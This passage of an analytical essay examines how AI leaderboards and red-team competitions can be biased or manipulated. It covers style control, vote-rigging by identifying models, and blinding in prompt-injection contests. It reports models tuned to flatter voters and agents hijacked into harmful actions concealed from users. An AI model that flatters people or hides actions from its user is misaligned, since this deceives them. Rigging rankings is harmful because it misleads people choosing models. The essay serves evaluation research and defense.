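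The experimental version's answers seem to have been wordy and flattering. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* suggests that Meta had tuned it toward detailed, clearly formatted answers. A reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter complained that it was hard to find an answer that did not open with praise such as "That's a very insightful question!" This is one reader's impression, but others could check it against the more than 2,000 of the model's battles that the arena had released.

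The arena then tested the downloadable version. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that this version finished below the older GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and reproduces a post that put it in 32nd place. In Scale's ranking that September, it shared last place with o4-mini among 13 models.

Recognition is unlikely to explain the experimental version's success, because the public had never used that version. Voters may have liked how it wrote. But when The Decoder checked the ranking with style control, the experimental version had dropped only from second place to fifth, still far above the released version's 32nd.

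The remaining gap has two plausible explanations. Meta's tuning may have improved the content of the answers as well as their style, or voters may have responded to something that counts of tokens, headers, lists and bold passages do not measure. The second probably explains at least part of the gap, since the model fell when Chen and colleagues also controlled for tone and emoji. Praise for the user's question, for example, adds only a few words to an answer, so controlling for length would barely account for it.

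Arena now requires developers who publish a score before a model's release to confirm in writing that the released model will be identical to the one it tested. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the ranking until it can test the model again. This rule prevents a repeat of the mismatch, but a company can still release a model tuned to please voters.

### Should a ranking remove style at all?

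Dubois and colleagues call an answer's length a mediator, a step through which the model affects the vote. This is more precise than LMSYS's description of style as a possible confounder, meaning an outside factor that creates a misleading link between two things. Hot weather, for example, links ice cream sales to drownings because it increases both. Length is not an outside factor in this sense, because it depends on the model.

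Whether to remove a mediator depends on what the ranking is for. LMSYS acknowledges that the definition of a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation".

One argument for removing the effect of style from rankings is that users can change a model's style by asking, for example, for shorter answers, but they can't improve its knowledge of chemistry that way. Ranking longer answers higher also gives developers a reason to make their models wordier, which wastes readers' time. Wu and Aji's experiment with crowd workers suggests that a fluent, detailed answer can win even when its advice is absurd.

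However, style is part of what people want from a chatbot. Numbered steps help someone follow instructions for changing a tire, and many GPT-4o users were upset when its successor seemed colder. LMArena lists tone, formatting and emotional resonance alongside helpfulness as parts of human preference. If a ranking is supposed to measure which model people like to use, removing the effects of style makes it less accurate.

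Correcting for style may also remove some substance. LMSYS gives the example of a model that explains its reasoning step by step, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate. The regression would attribute some of the votes for accuracy to length, which would lower the model's rating.

An experiment can avoid this problem by changing the style while keeping the content fixed. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) presents the same scientific idea to AI judges in several styles and measures how its scores and rank change. The judges respond to style as well as content. LMSYS announced plans for randomized trials of length and formatting with human voters, which would provide much better evidence than regressions on ordinary votes.

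Until such trials exist, publishing both rankings is a sensible compromise. The uncorrected ranking is more useful to a person who will use a chatbot without customizing it, while the style-controlled one is more useful to a company that will give the model its own instructions about length and layout. The style-controlled ranking is also a better, though imperfect, guide to which model answers correctly more often.

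### Why style control leaves loyalty in place

Style control adjusts for preferences that many voters apply to every model. A voter who recognizes Claude and favors it helps Claude whatever the length of its answer. The calculation has no term for this favoritism, so the extra votes raise Claude's strength score.

In a simple example, two equally good models, A and B, are compared in 1,000 battles. A gives the longer answer in 500 battles and the shorter one in the other 500. Ordinary voters choose the longer answer 56% of the time. In the second row of the table, 5% of voters recognize A and always vote for it.

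| Voters | A's wins when its answer is longer | A's wins when its answer is shorter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary | 280 of 500 | 220 of 500 | 500 of 1,000 |
| 5% loyal to A | 291 of 500 | 234 of 500 | 525 of 1,000 |

Let d be the difference in strength between A and B, and let g be the effect of having the longer answer. With the loyal voters included, the regression has to satisfy

d + g = ln(291 / 209) = 0.331

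d − g = ln(234 / 266) = −0.128

The solution is g = 0.230 and d = 0.101. The length estimate, g, is about right, since it would be 0.241 without loyal voters. But d should be zero because the models are equally good, and a value of 0.101 gives A a lead of about 18 rating points. Without style control the lead would be about 17, so in this case the correction removes none of the bias.

More votes would not separate a model's strength from the advantage it gains from being recognized. Suppose recognition adds λ_A to the log-odds of model A winning whenever it competes. Then A's strength, β_A, and the recognition bonus appear in the formula only as the sum β_A + λ_A. A strong model without fans and a weaker model with fans can therefore produce exactly the same votes, and no calculation from the votes alone can distinguish them. The same problem arises when a voter sincerely judges Claude's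 answers more generously because of its reputation.

Style control can remove part of the bias if voters recognize a model by a feature that the calculation includes. Suppose fans recognize model A by its headers and vote for it only when headers appear. A's wins will then correlate with headers, and the coefficient for headers will absorb some of the effect. But the same coefficient applies to all models, and only A gains loyal votes from headers, so style control corrects A too little and slightly penalizes every other model that uses headers.

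A more precise measure of style doesn't solve the problem either. A classifier could score how much each answer resembles Claude's writing, and the regression could include that score as a feature. But classifiers can identify Claude so reliably that the score would be almost the same as the variable that marks an answer as Claude's, so the regression could hardly separate their effects. Adjusting for the score might remove the loyal votes, or it might remove votes that Claude earned with better answers.

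A regression needs a recorded circumstance that makes recognition more likely in some of a model's battles than in others, such as the earlier part of the conversation. Scale's calculation has a term for the model that the user was already talking to, and Arena's has one for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. A Gemini model sometimes takes over a conversation from another Gemini model and sometimes from Claude. If it wins more often in the first case, its general strength cannot explain the difference.

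That difference may have causes other than recognition. LMArena found in 2025 that Gemini models did better when the previous winning reply also came from a Gemini model, while the results for GPT models were mixed. Users may have recognized the style, or liked the consistency without recognizing it. The models may also write better answers when they continue text that resembles their own. Arena's term corrects for the advantage whatever its cause, but only when the conversation has an earlier reply from the same company. If a Claude fan opens a new chat and recognizes Claude from its first answer, the vote still counts toward Claude's strength.

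## Identifying models in order to manipulate votes

An attacker who wants to raise a model's ranking in an arena can use software to recognize the model, without being able to recognize its style themselves. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* simulates an attacker who votes for the target model whenever the software detects it and otherwise moves on to a new battle. Voting against the target instead lowers its ranking.

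Such an attacker satisfies the argument's first three premises almost by definition. The open question is whether a few people could cast enough of these votes to change a ranking.

### Asking a model for its name

The simplest way to identify a model is to ask it. The success rate of more than 90% for "Who are you?" applies to the seven models in the paper's main results, but the researchers tested 22, and the rate was lower for some of the others. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o named itself or its developer in only 16.4% of replies to that question, but in 99.9% of replies to "What is your model name?" Gemini 1.5 Flash named neither itself nor its developer in reply to any of the five questions the researchers tried.

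*The Leaderboard Illusion* used the same method to find out who was testing unreleased models. From January to March 2025, the researchers' program collected 5,864 battles and asked the models who they were, sometimes asking for only their name and who trained them. The replies linked 64 code-named models to ten developers. Meta had 27 on the main arena shortly before it released Llama 4. Another 14 models, including "kiwi" and "pegasus", gave no reply that pointed to a developer.

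The researchers relied on the arena's name filter to keep these battles out of the ranking. As a further precaution, they asked a trivial second question, such as the capital of England, and voted only for ties. The filter therefore stops a manipulator, who needs the votes to count, but not a competitor who only wants to know what Meta is testing.

### Recognizing answers to a prepared prompt

A manipulator can get past the filter with a classifier. Manipulators have an advantage over most people who try to identify models from text because they choose the prompt. They can ask every public model the same question in advance, collect the answers and train a classifier for that question alone.

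The researchers tested this on their 22 models with eight kinds of prompts, including ordinary chat in five languages, coding and mathematics. They used 200 prompts of each kind and collected 50 answers per model to each prompt. For each combination of prompt and target model, they trained a logistic regression on 80 answers and tested it on 20 others. About half of the answers came from the target, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

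On English prompts, using only the number of words in an answer gave 67% to 78% accuracy, depending on the target. Counting how often each word occurred raised accuracy to between 92.0% for Qwen2 72B and 95.8% for GPT-4o-mini. Specialized prompts and prompts in languages other than English worked best, and with a well-chosen prompt most of the models were recognizable more than 95% of the time.

Collecting the answers is cheap. The researchers estimated that 50 answers from each of 30 models would cost at most $2.20 per prompt at the prices of the time, or $440 for 200 prompts. That would have been nearly the whole cost of attacking an arena without defenses.

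### How many votes it takes

The researchers estimated the effect on the ranking by adding simulated attacks to 1.67 million real votes from the arena. They assumed a detector with 95% accuracy and recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 battles that the attacker started.

| Target and change in rank | Votes cast | Battles started |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
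| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental), 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| ChatGPT-4o, 1st to 5th | 1,315 | 82,000 |
| Llama 13B, 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| Llama 13B, 129th to 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 |

The number of battles measures the attacker's effort better than the number of votes. With 129 models and random pairing, each model appears in only about 1.6% of battles, so the attacker had to start 66 battles for each vote. At one battle a minute, day and night, moving Claude from fifth to first place would have taken nearly five months.

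A model's rating is also harder to move when the model already has many votes. Suppose a model has won half of its 10,000 battles against average opponents. Another 500 wins would raise its rating by about 17 points. If it had won half of 50,000 battles, the same 500 wins would add only 3 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 47,703 votes when the simulation began and Llama 13B had 2,443, which helps explain why Llama's rating was so much easier to move. A newly released model should be an especially easy target, because it has few votes and the arena tends to show it more often.

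### False alarms

The researchers measured the detector's 95% accuracy on a set of answers of which half came from the target. Its identifications would be less reliable in an arena with about 200 models, where the target takes part in only about 1% of battles.

Suppose an attacker starts 10,000 battles and runs the detector on both answers in each. The detector misses 5% of the target's answers and wrongly accepts 5% of everyone else's. The target appears in 100 battles, and the detector finds it in 95 of them. In each of the other 9,900 battles, the probability that it wrongly accepts at least one answer is

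1 − 0.95² = 0.0975

That makes about 965 false alarms. Only 95 of 1,060 alarms, or 9%, would be correct.

The simulation assumed a 5% rate of false alarms, but its results suggest that the attacker never voted because of one. If false alarms had triggered votes, the attacker would have voted in more than 10% of battles. In the run that took Claude to first place, the attacker voted in 1.5%, about as often as Claude appeared. The researchers also varied the detector's accuracy in the attack that moved Llama 13B up 50 places. The attacker voted in 1.56% of battles with a perfect detector and 1.38% with a 90% accurate one. Votes triggered by false alarms would have raised the second figure to around 20%.

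This omission may not much change the number of battles needed. If the mistaken votes are spread evenly over the other models, each model gains about as many as it loses. In another run, the attacker voted at random whenever the detector did not find the target, and Claude reached first place after 192,000 battles, slightly fewer than the 206,000 it needed when the attacker abstained in those cases.

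False alarms would, however, make the attack much easier to notice. At the rates in the example, the attacker would cast nearly 32,000 useless votes along with 3,127 useful ones. If the detector repeatedly mistook one particular rival for the target, the false alarms could also hurt the attacker by promoting that rival.

A stricter detector would reduce the problem. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of other models' answers and still caught 80% of the target's, the same 10,000 battles would produce 80 hits and about 20 false alarms. The researchers did not report whether their detectors could reach this accuracy. A model's own developer hardly needs a detector, because it can compare an arena answer with its logs of the model's output.

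Some target models also appear much more than 1% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for models from Reka, a smaller company.

| Share of battles with the target | Hits in 10,000 battles | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 965 | 9% |
| 34% | 3,230 | 644 | 83% |

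If the target model appeared in 34% of battles, an attacker could cast 3,127 correct votes in fewer than 10,000 battles. But 34% was a one-day peak in a sample of roughly 150 battles a day, so an attacker could not count on that rate for long. A model that appears so often also receives honest votes faster, which dilute the fake ones.

### Voting when the target is absent

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears wastes most battles. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that the attacker can also use the other battles to raise the target's ranking.

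The Bradley–Terry calculation fits all models' strengths together, so a vote between two models can change a third model's rating. Suppose the target is ranked just below model R, and R meets model X in a battle. A vote for X lowers R's rating, so the target may overtake R. The vote also raises X's rating. If the target has often played against X, its past results now count as results against a stronger opponent, so its own rating rises slightly.

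In this attack, software identifies both models in a battle and calculates how each possible vote, including a tie or an abstention, would change the ratings. It then picks the option that most improves the target model's position relative to the model just above it. The calculation needs the arena's past votes, many of which are public. A simpler version uses only the published ratings.

Phi-3-small, a small Microsoft model, rose 15 places with about 27,000 manipulated votes, compared with one place for the same number of ordinary votes. But Phi-3-small was a favorable case. In an idealized test where the attacker knew every model's name, Min and colleagues cast 20,000 votes for each of six mostly small models. Voting in every battle raised them by about ten places on average, compared with at most five for attacks focused on the target's own battles. Another 22 models, many of them better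 known, gained only about two places on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from fifth to fourth, and GPT-4o-mini did not move.

Min and colleagues ran a smaller but more realistic test that included identification errors. They trained a classifier that distinguished 25 models with 79% accuracy, compared with 4% by chance, and ran the attack on about 23,000 real votes. The four target models rose by an average of about five places when the attacker had the past votes and three when the attacker had only the ratings. When the attacker voted only in the target's battles, the target rose less than two places, even with perfect identification.

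Here a wrong identification could lead to a wrong vote, so the simulation did count the attacker's mistakes. Their effect on the attack was limited because it does not depend on finding one rare model among many. The attacker can use nearly every battle, and correct identifications outnumber wrong ones by almost four to one. However, the attacker had to tell apart only 25 models in the simulation, while the real arena had over 190.

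The classifier also worked on answers from the arena itself. Min and colleagues collected 360 answers from three models through the arena's side-by-side mode, and the classifier attributed 328 of them correctly. The attack still worked when the ranking was corrected for answer length, raising the targets by about four places on average.

### Telling similar models apart

Word counts work less well on models that write alike, which is the problem *InterPol* addresses. Its detector is a small language model that learns to give the target's answers higher scores than anyone else's. To give it difficult practice material, the researchers train a second model to imitate the target and then blend the imitator with its own earlier, untrained state:

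blended weights = (1 − α) × weights before training + α × weights after training

The closer α is to 1, the more the blended model sounds like the target. The detector is trained first on answers from a blend with α = 0.5 and then on harder ones with α = 0.75.

In each test, the detector saw one answer from the target and one from another model, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers compared the targets with 11 models of varying quality and then with seven models close to them in the arena's ranking.

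| Target | Word counts, 11 varied models | InterPol, 11 varied models | InterPol, 7 similarly rated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.9% | 90.8% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7% | 100.0% | 80.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.1% | 94.6% | 98.9% |

Models ranked close together are not necessarily the most similar in style. The detector distinguished GPT-4o from the smaller GPT-4o-mini with 74.0% accuracy, lower than its accuracy against most models rated similarly to GPT-4o. Its lowest accuracy was 58.0%, slightly better than chance, for Gemini 2.5 Pro against GLM-4.6. In a separate test with GPT-5 as the target, it reached 96.0%.

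The paper's headline figure, an average relative gain of 32% in accuracy, overstates the method's advance because the comparison includes detectors that use only length. An ordinary neural classifier identified GPT-4o 89.8% of the time, one point below InterPol, and was better than InterPol at separating Gemini from similarly rated models (85.1%). Every test pair contained the target model, so these results do not measure how often the detector would raise a false alarm in the many battles without that model.

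The researchers also simulated attacks on a ranking built from about 140,000 votes that the arena released in July 2025. Moving OpenAI's o3 from fifth place to first took 45,800 battles if the attacker voted only for o3, and 22,200 if the attacker also voted against the three models that started at the top. Reaching second place took 16,800 battles with the first strategy and 2,000 with the second.

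How the attacker voted often mattered more than which detector the attacker used. When the attacker also voted against the leaders, a detector that used only the number of words in each answer brought o3 to first place in 22,200 battles, the same number as with InterPol. Better identification helped more when the target started far down the list. Llama 4 Scout, which started in 45th place, needed 64,700 battles to reach first with InterPol and 99,300 with the word-count detector.

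So crude a detector would probably not do this well in practice. In the simulation, an attacker using it cast 2,137 votes to reach first place, while one using InterPol cast 3,066 in the same number of battles. Frequent false alarms should have led to more votes with the crude detector, not fewer, so this simulation also seems to treat errors mainly as missed chances to vote. The researchers caution that their figures are suitable for comparing methods, not for estimating what an attack on a live site would require.

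### Making an attack expensive

An arena cannot rule out manipulation completely, since a rich attacker could simply pay many people to vote. It can make the attack expensive, though, and *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* gives a formula for the cost:

cost = ⌈N / m⌉ × (price of an account) + N × (price of an action) + (price of the detector)

N is the number of actions the attacker needs, such as starting a battle or casting a vote, and m is the number the arena allows per account. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole account.

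Suppose an account costs $1 and allows 100 battles, and getting past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, costs a fifth of a cent. For 206,000 battles, the attacker pays $2,060 for accounts, $412 for CAPTCHAs and $440 for the detector. The total of $2,912 is trivial for a company that wants its model in first place. If the arena instead requires a phone number that costs $5 and allows only 20 battles per account, the accounts alone cost $51,500. Login requirements and rate limits work best together because the formula multiplies their effects.

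Requiring a login is little trouble for most honest visitors, who already have an email address or a phone number, but some will behave differently or stay away once they are no longer anonymous. A strict limit on battles frustrates the most active users. The researchers suggest basing the limit on ordinary visitors' usage, for example the median.

The most expensive obstacle on their list is a rule that ignores votes on repeated prompts or gives them less weight. An attacker who then needs a new classifier for each prompt has to pay about $2.20 per action, or more than $450,000 over 206,000 battles.

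Newer detectors largely get around this defense. With the classifier by Min and colleagues, an attacker could still raise the target models' ranks using prompts that were not in its training data. *InterPol* tested its detector only on new prompts. An attacker can therefore train either detector once and then ask a different question in every battle.

### Finding suspicious voters

The arena can also look for accounts whose votes are unusual. For each vote, it estimates the probability that an ordinary user would have made the same choice. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood L of the account's whole voting record, and the test statistic is

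T = −2 ln L

A high T means an improbable record. The arena then simulates many honest users and flags the account if fewer than 1% of them have a T at least as high.

This test also wrongly flags about 1% of honest users, which would be almost 4,800 of the 477,000 people in the arena's voting data. People in that data cast only 3.5 votes each on average, too few to judge anyone's intentions well. An attacker with enough accounts could cast that few votes from each one.

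An attacker can also imitate ordinary voters. In simulations for *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, the test caught attackers who voted at random when the target was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking in such battles. The researchers' answer is to publish slightly false ratings. An attacker who copies them will vote in a way that fits the false ratings better than the true ones, and the arena can measure this with the ratio

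Λ = P(votes | published ratings) / P(votes | true ratings)

A high ratio suggests that the voter is working from the published list. Larger errors in the published ratings expose more attackers, but they also make the ranking less accurate for everyone else. The arena would also have to keep its recent votes secret, because anyone who has them can calculate the true ratings. This secrecy is a serious drawback because it would make the ranking harder for outsiders to check.

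Min and colleagues tested several defenses against their own attacks and found none sufficient. Suspending accounts that made the same choice 100 times in a row removed 80% of the gain from an attack that abstained whenever the target was absent, but an attacker can avoid suspension by varying the votes. The anomaly test detected the attack that used past votes, but when they mixed in about 20% ordinary votes, detection fell to 20% and the target lost less than 15% of its gain. The attack that used public ratings was hard to detect even without ordinary votes mixed in.

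They also tried deleting votes that contradicted a model's expected win rate. When they deleted every vote against a model with more than a 70% chance of winning, their attacks still raised a model six or seven places. Such a filter would also distort an honest ranking. If model A beats model B in 75% of battles, the filter deletes the 25% that B wins, and A appears never to lose to B.

### Motives and known attempts

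A developer has the strongest motive to manipulate a ranking, because first place is valuable publicity. It also has the best means, because it can recognize its own model more reliably than any outsider can. Other people could have a financial motive too, for instance if they bet on which model would finish first.

In early 2025, though, some developers could improve their scores without fake votes, so they had less reason to risk a scandal over them. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the arena let these developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. This rewards luck even when the versions are equally good. The researchers, many of whom worked for the AI company Cohere, submitted two identical copies of one of its models. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored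 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

The arena learned of the weakness before the public did. It received the findings of *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* in August 2024, and its staff then worked with the researchers on defenses. Min and colleagues sent their own warning in September. When the first of these papers appeared in January 2025, the arena already had bot protection, rate limits and a system for detecting malicious users, and it was adding CAPTCHAs and logins.

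In the same paper, the arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking. That statement is almost two years old, and it was never strong evidence that nobody had tried. The arena would probably have noticed a clumsy attacker, but one who voted like an ordinary visitor in most battles and spread the manipulative votes over many accounts might have left nothing for it to notice.

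## Whether attackers in red-team competitions can pick their targets

In a red-team competition, where people win prizes for making AI models misbehave, an attacker who recognizes a model can decide whether to target it, just as a manipulator in an arena can use recognition to decide how to vote. Choosing targets this way can distort a model's attack success rate, which depends on who attacks the model as well as how well it resists.

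### Why organizers hide the names

If attackers know that Claude models are hard to break, those who want prize money may choose easier targets, while those who want to impress other attackers may seek Claude out. Claude looks safer than it is if the best attackers stay away and most attempts come from beginners, and less safe than it is if the best attackers concentrate on it.

Knowing a model's name also helps attackers choose a method. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), points out that real adversaries tailor their techniques to particular targets. In that competition, run by the security company Gray Swan, the most successful methods differed between OpenAI's models, Claude models and models with downloadable weights. An attacker who knows the model family can start with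 a method that is likely to work.

These distortions matter because people use the results to choose between models. CAISI recommends such comparisons to help users learn about the risks of models they might adopt.

### How Gray Swan hid 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, published in March 2026, reports the results of the competition. The 464 participants planted instructions in material such as emails, code files and web pages. An attack succeeded if an AI agent that read the material took a specified harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent also had to do this without revealing it to its user. Participants made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded.

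The website gave the models different false names for each participant and listed them alphabetically by those names. It started each participant on the first model in their list, so the starting model was effectively random, and about 36 people would have started on each of the 13 models. Participants could then switch models whenever they liked.

Giving each participant different names for the models makes it harder for participants to share what they learn. If everyone knew a model as "Polaris", one participant could post that Polaris was hopeless to attack, and others would avoid it.

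Participants still had some clues to which model they were attacking. Three of the models could not process images, so the organizers left them out of the scenarios in which an agent operates a computer by looking at its screen. They added GPT-5.1 only for the second of the two main rounds. A participant who noticed that a name was missing or new could have narrowed down which model it referred to. Participants also read the agents' replies, so people who used the same models at work might have recognized their style.

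Neither the paper nor its appendices report any test of whether participants recognized the models, so the number who did is unknown. A short questionnaire at the end would have provided the data for a blinding index like those used in drug trials.

### Where the attackers went

Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and models with more attackers did not have clearly higher or lower success rates. The number of attempts varied more, with about 12,000 on Claude Opus 4.5 and 19,600 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

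This difference could arise even if no one recognized either model. Participants may switch models when their attacks keep failing and stay when their attacks succeed, without knowing either model's name. Hiding names cannot prevent this, because participants are reacting to how the model behaves.

Attackers behaved differently in an earlier Gray Swan competition, held in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Each model had a code name, taken from a star or constellation, that was the same for everyone. In the results Gray Swan (2025) published, some of the most robust models drew the most attempts.

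| Competition | Model | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 118,905 | 1.61% |
| 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 76,228 | 6.49% |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 12,000 | 0.5% |
| 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 19,600 | 8.5% |

The prize rules probably explain the 2025 pattern. In Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, participants earned no extra points for breaking the same model on the same task twice, so once they had broken the easy models, they had a reason to move on to the hard ones. Five people tied for first place with 924 successes each, presumably one for every combination of model and task that counted. The top participants therefore had to attack nearly every model, whatever its reputation.

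When a model joins a competition can also affect its results. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 competition near the end, when participants already had weeks of practice and attacks that worked on other models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that the late start may have inflated o3's attack success rate.

### Same number of attackers, different skill

Suppose two models are equally robust and each draws 150 attackers. Against either model, skilled attackers succeed in 4% of attempts and novices in 0.5%. If skilled attackers make a share q of the attempts on a model, its measured success rate is

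q × 4% + (1 − q) × 0.5%

If skilled attackers make half of the attempts on the first model but only a fifth of those on the second, the attack success rates are 2.25% and 1.2%. The second model looks almost twice as safe, although the models are identical and drew equal numbers of attackers.

The 2026 competition was vulnerable to this kind of distortion because the top 50 participants made about 88% of the attempts, roughly 4,800 each, compared with about 80 each for the other 414. If 140 people attacked a model, most of them may have barely tried, so the number of attackers is a poor guide to whose attempts determined its success rate. One participant made 63 nearly identical successful attacks across nine models and 21 of the 41 scenarios.

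The researchers also defend the ranking on the grounds that successes on each model rose roughly in line with attempts and the order of the models stayed largely stable. But a steady mix of attackers would produce the same pattern. If skilled attackers made a fifth of the attempts on a model every week, its measured rate would stay at 1.2% throughout.

Gray Swan could check for this with data it already has by comparing two models using only attempts by people who attacked both. In the example, each skilled attacker would succeed about 4% of the time on both models and each novice about 0.5%, so the false difference would disappear. The comparison would not correct for people who saved their best ideas for one model.

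Uneven attention has a more direct effect on another common measure, the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. In 2026 this was 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 35.1% for Opus 4.5. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Opus received an average of 324 attempts per scenario and Gemini 530. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success in every scenario, 324 attempts would have an 80% chance of breaking a scenario and 530 would have a 93% chance. A model that receives more attempts will therefore look worse on this measure even if it is no easier to break.

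### Assigning targets at random

The simplest way to stop attackers from choosing their targets is to assign the targets. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, 2,244 people each had 50 minutes to attack a randomly chosen model, according to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*. The models came from eight organizations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. If participants have to attack the model they get, they can't avoid it even if they recognize it. They might still give up sooner on a model they think is hard to break, or use a method they know works on that model's family.

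In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) used random assignment over a longer period. They assigned each of 947 participants to one of seven models, about 135 per model, and each participant kept the same model throughout. The participants produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded.

Random assignment balances skill only on average, and the balance can be poor when a few people do most of the attacking. If Gray Swan had permanently assigned each of its 50 most active participants to one of the 13 models at random, each model would have received about four on average, but one could easily have received two and another six.

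Having everyone attack every model avoids this problem. *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* sets out the rules of a contest run by the mobile industry association GSMA. Participants work in groups of 20 to 30, and each group attacks one model for 25 minutes before moving on to the next, until everyone has attacked them all. The same people therefore attack every model for the same length of time. Because people improve with practice, the comparison is fairest if the groups start with different models. However, 25 minutes may be too short to develop the strongest attacks.

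GSMA also disqualifies anyone who tries to identify a model's owner, and Gray Swan threatened to do the same in 2025. Such rules may deter participants from asking a model for its name, but they can't prevent someone from silently recognizing its writing style.

### Running the same attacks on every model

Organizers can also let participants choose their targets, then run a fixed set of the resulting attacks on every model. After the 2026 competition, the researchers selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran the set on the 13 models and two others, but skipped the computer-use attacks for models that could not process images.

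Success rates were much higher than in the competition because every attack in the set had already worked at least once. Opus 4.5 again had the lowest rate, at 2.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the most vulnerable model in the competition, had a rate of 45%, lower than Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%).

Opus's advantage over Gemini is therefore unlikely to be due to who attacked each model. Gemini's last place in the competition is less certain. It may be partly due to who attacked it or which scenarios they chose, since Gemini was especially vulnerable when operating a computer.

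A fixed set of attacks still reflects the choices people made during the competition. Of the 2,679 attacks, 344 were found on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 on Opus 4.5. Attacks found on weak models seldom work on strong ones. For example, attacks found on Qwen3 VL succeeded 0% of the time on Opus, but those found on Opus succeeded on every other model, at rates from 44% to 81%. If skilled attackers had recognized Opus and avoided it, the set would contain fewer attacks that could break it, and Opus would look safer in the rerun too.

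A rough calculation suggests how large this bias could be. Opus's 2.5% rate means that about 67 of the 2,679 attacks worked on it. At least 22 of these successes came from the 44 attacks found on Opus, because at least half of those worked again. If participants had found another 44 attacks on Opus, and half of those had also worked in the rerun, its rate would have risen by nearly a third, to about 3.3%. That is still far below Gemini's 45%.

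Models that were not in the competition have an advantage, because nobody has developed attacks specifically for them. Attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two added models, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. This advantage cannot explain the whole gap. Even if all 344 attacks found on Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked on that model again, the remaining attacks would have succeeded against it about 37% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro resisted these attacks better, but people attacking it directly might have found weaknesses that these attacks missed.

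How researchers select attacks can introduce a different bias. Bazinska and colleagues reran all the successful attacks on their seven models and kept 210 with the highest average scores. They tested these on 34 models, at least 27 of which no participant had attacked. Choosing by average favors attacks that work on many models, so the set may miss a weakness that only one model has. The researchers ran each attack five times, so their results depend less on luck than those from the single run in the Gray Swan study.

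### When the grading differs between models

Even with identical attacks, two success rates are comparable only if the grading is equally accurate for both models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how a judge can create a false difference. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

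t × α + f × (1 − α)

In their example, attacks on two models both succeed 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. For the first model, the judge recognizes 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. For the second, it recognizes 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures, so the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks easier to break only because the judge makes different mistakes about it.

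A model's style can cause such mistakes without anyone recognizing the model. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding that judges often mistook safe responses of a kind distinctive to Claude 2.1 for harmful ones. Similar errors were rare with other models. Gray Swan's 2026 competition was less exposed to this problem because, in 39 of the 41 scenarios, software checked whether the agent had taken the specified action. In most scenarios, though, an AI judge also had to decide whether the agent's reply hid what had happened.

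### Exercises that look for flaws

Some public exercises have little reason to hide a model's name. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes an exercise at DEF CON in 2024 in which 495 hackers examined a single model, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. Because there was only one model, knowing its name could not affect their choice of target. According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, their task was to find flaws that the model's documentation did not mention.

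A small contest described in Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* also had a single target but kept the model's name secret. Secrecy could not affect which model people attacked, but it could make the model's known weaknesses harder to look up.

Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe three exercises from late 2024 that involved more than one model or were open to several countries:

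- In a pilot for ARIA, a program of the US standards agency NIST, 457 people enrolled to attack three models.
- At the security conference CAMLIS, organizers divided red-teamers chosen from the pilot's 30 highest scorers into two teams, which tested products from four model owners.
- A challenge organized with Singapore's government covered nine countries and languages.

They criticize companies' in-house red teaming partly because it is often not blinded well enough, but their paper does not say whether these three exercises hid the models' names.

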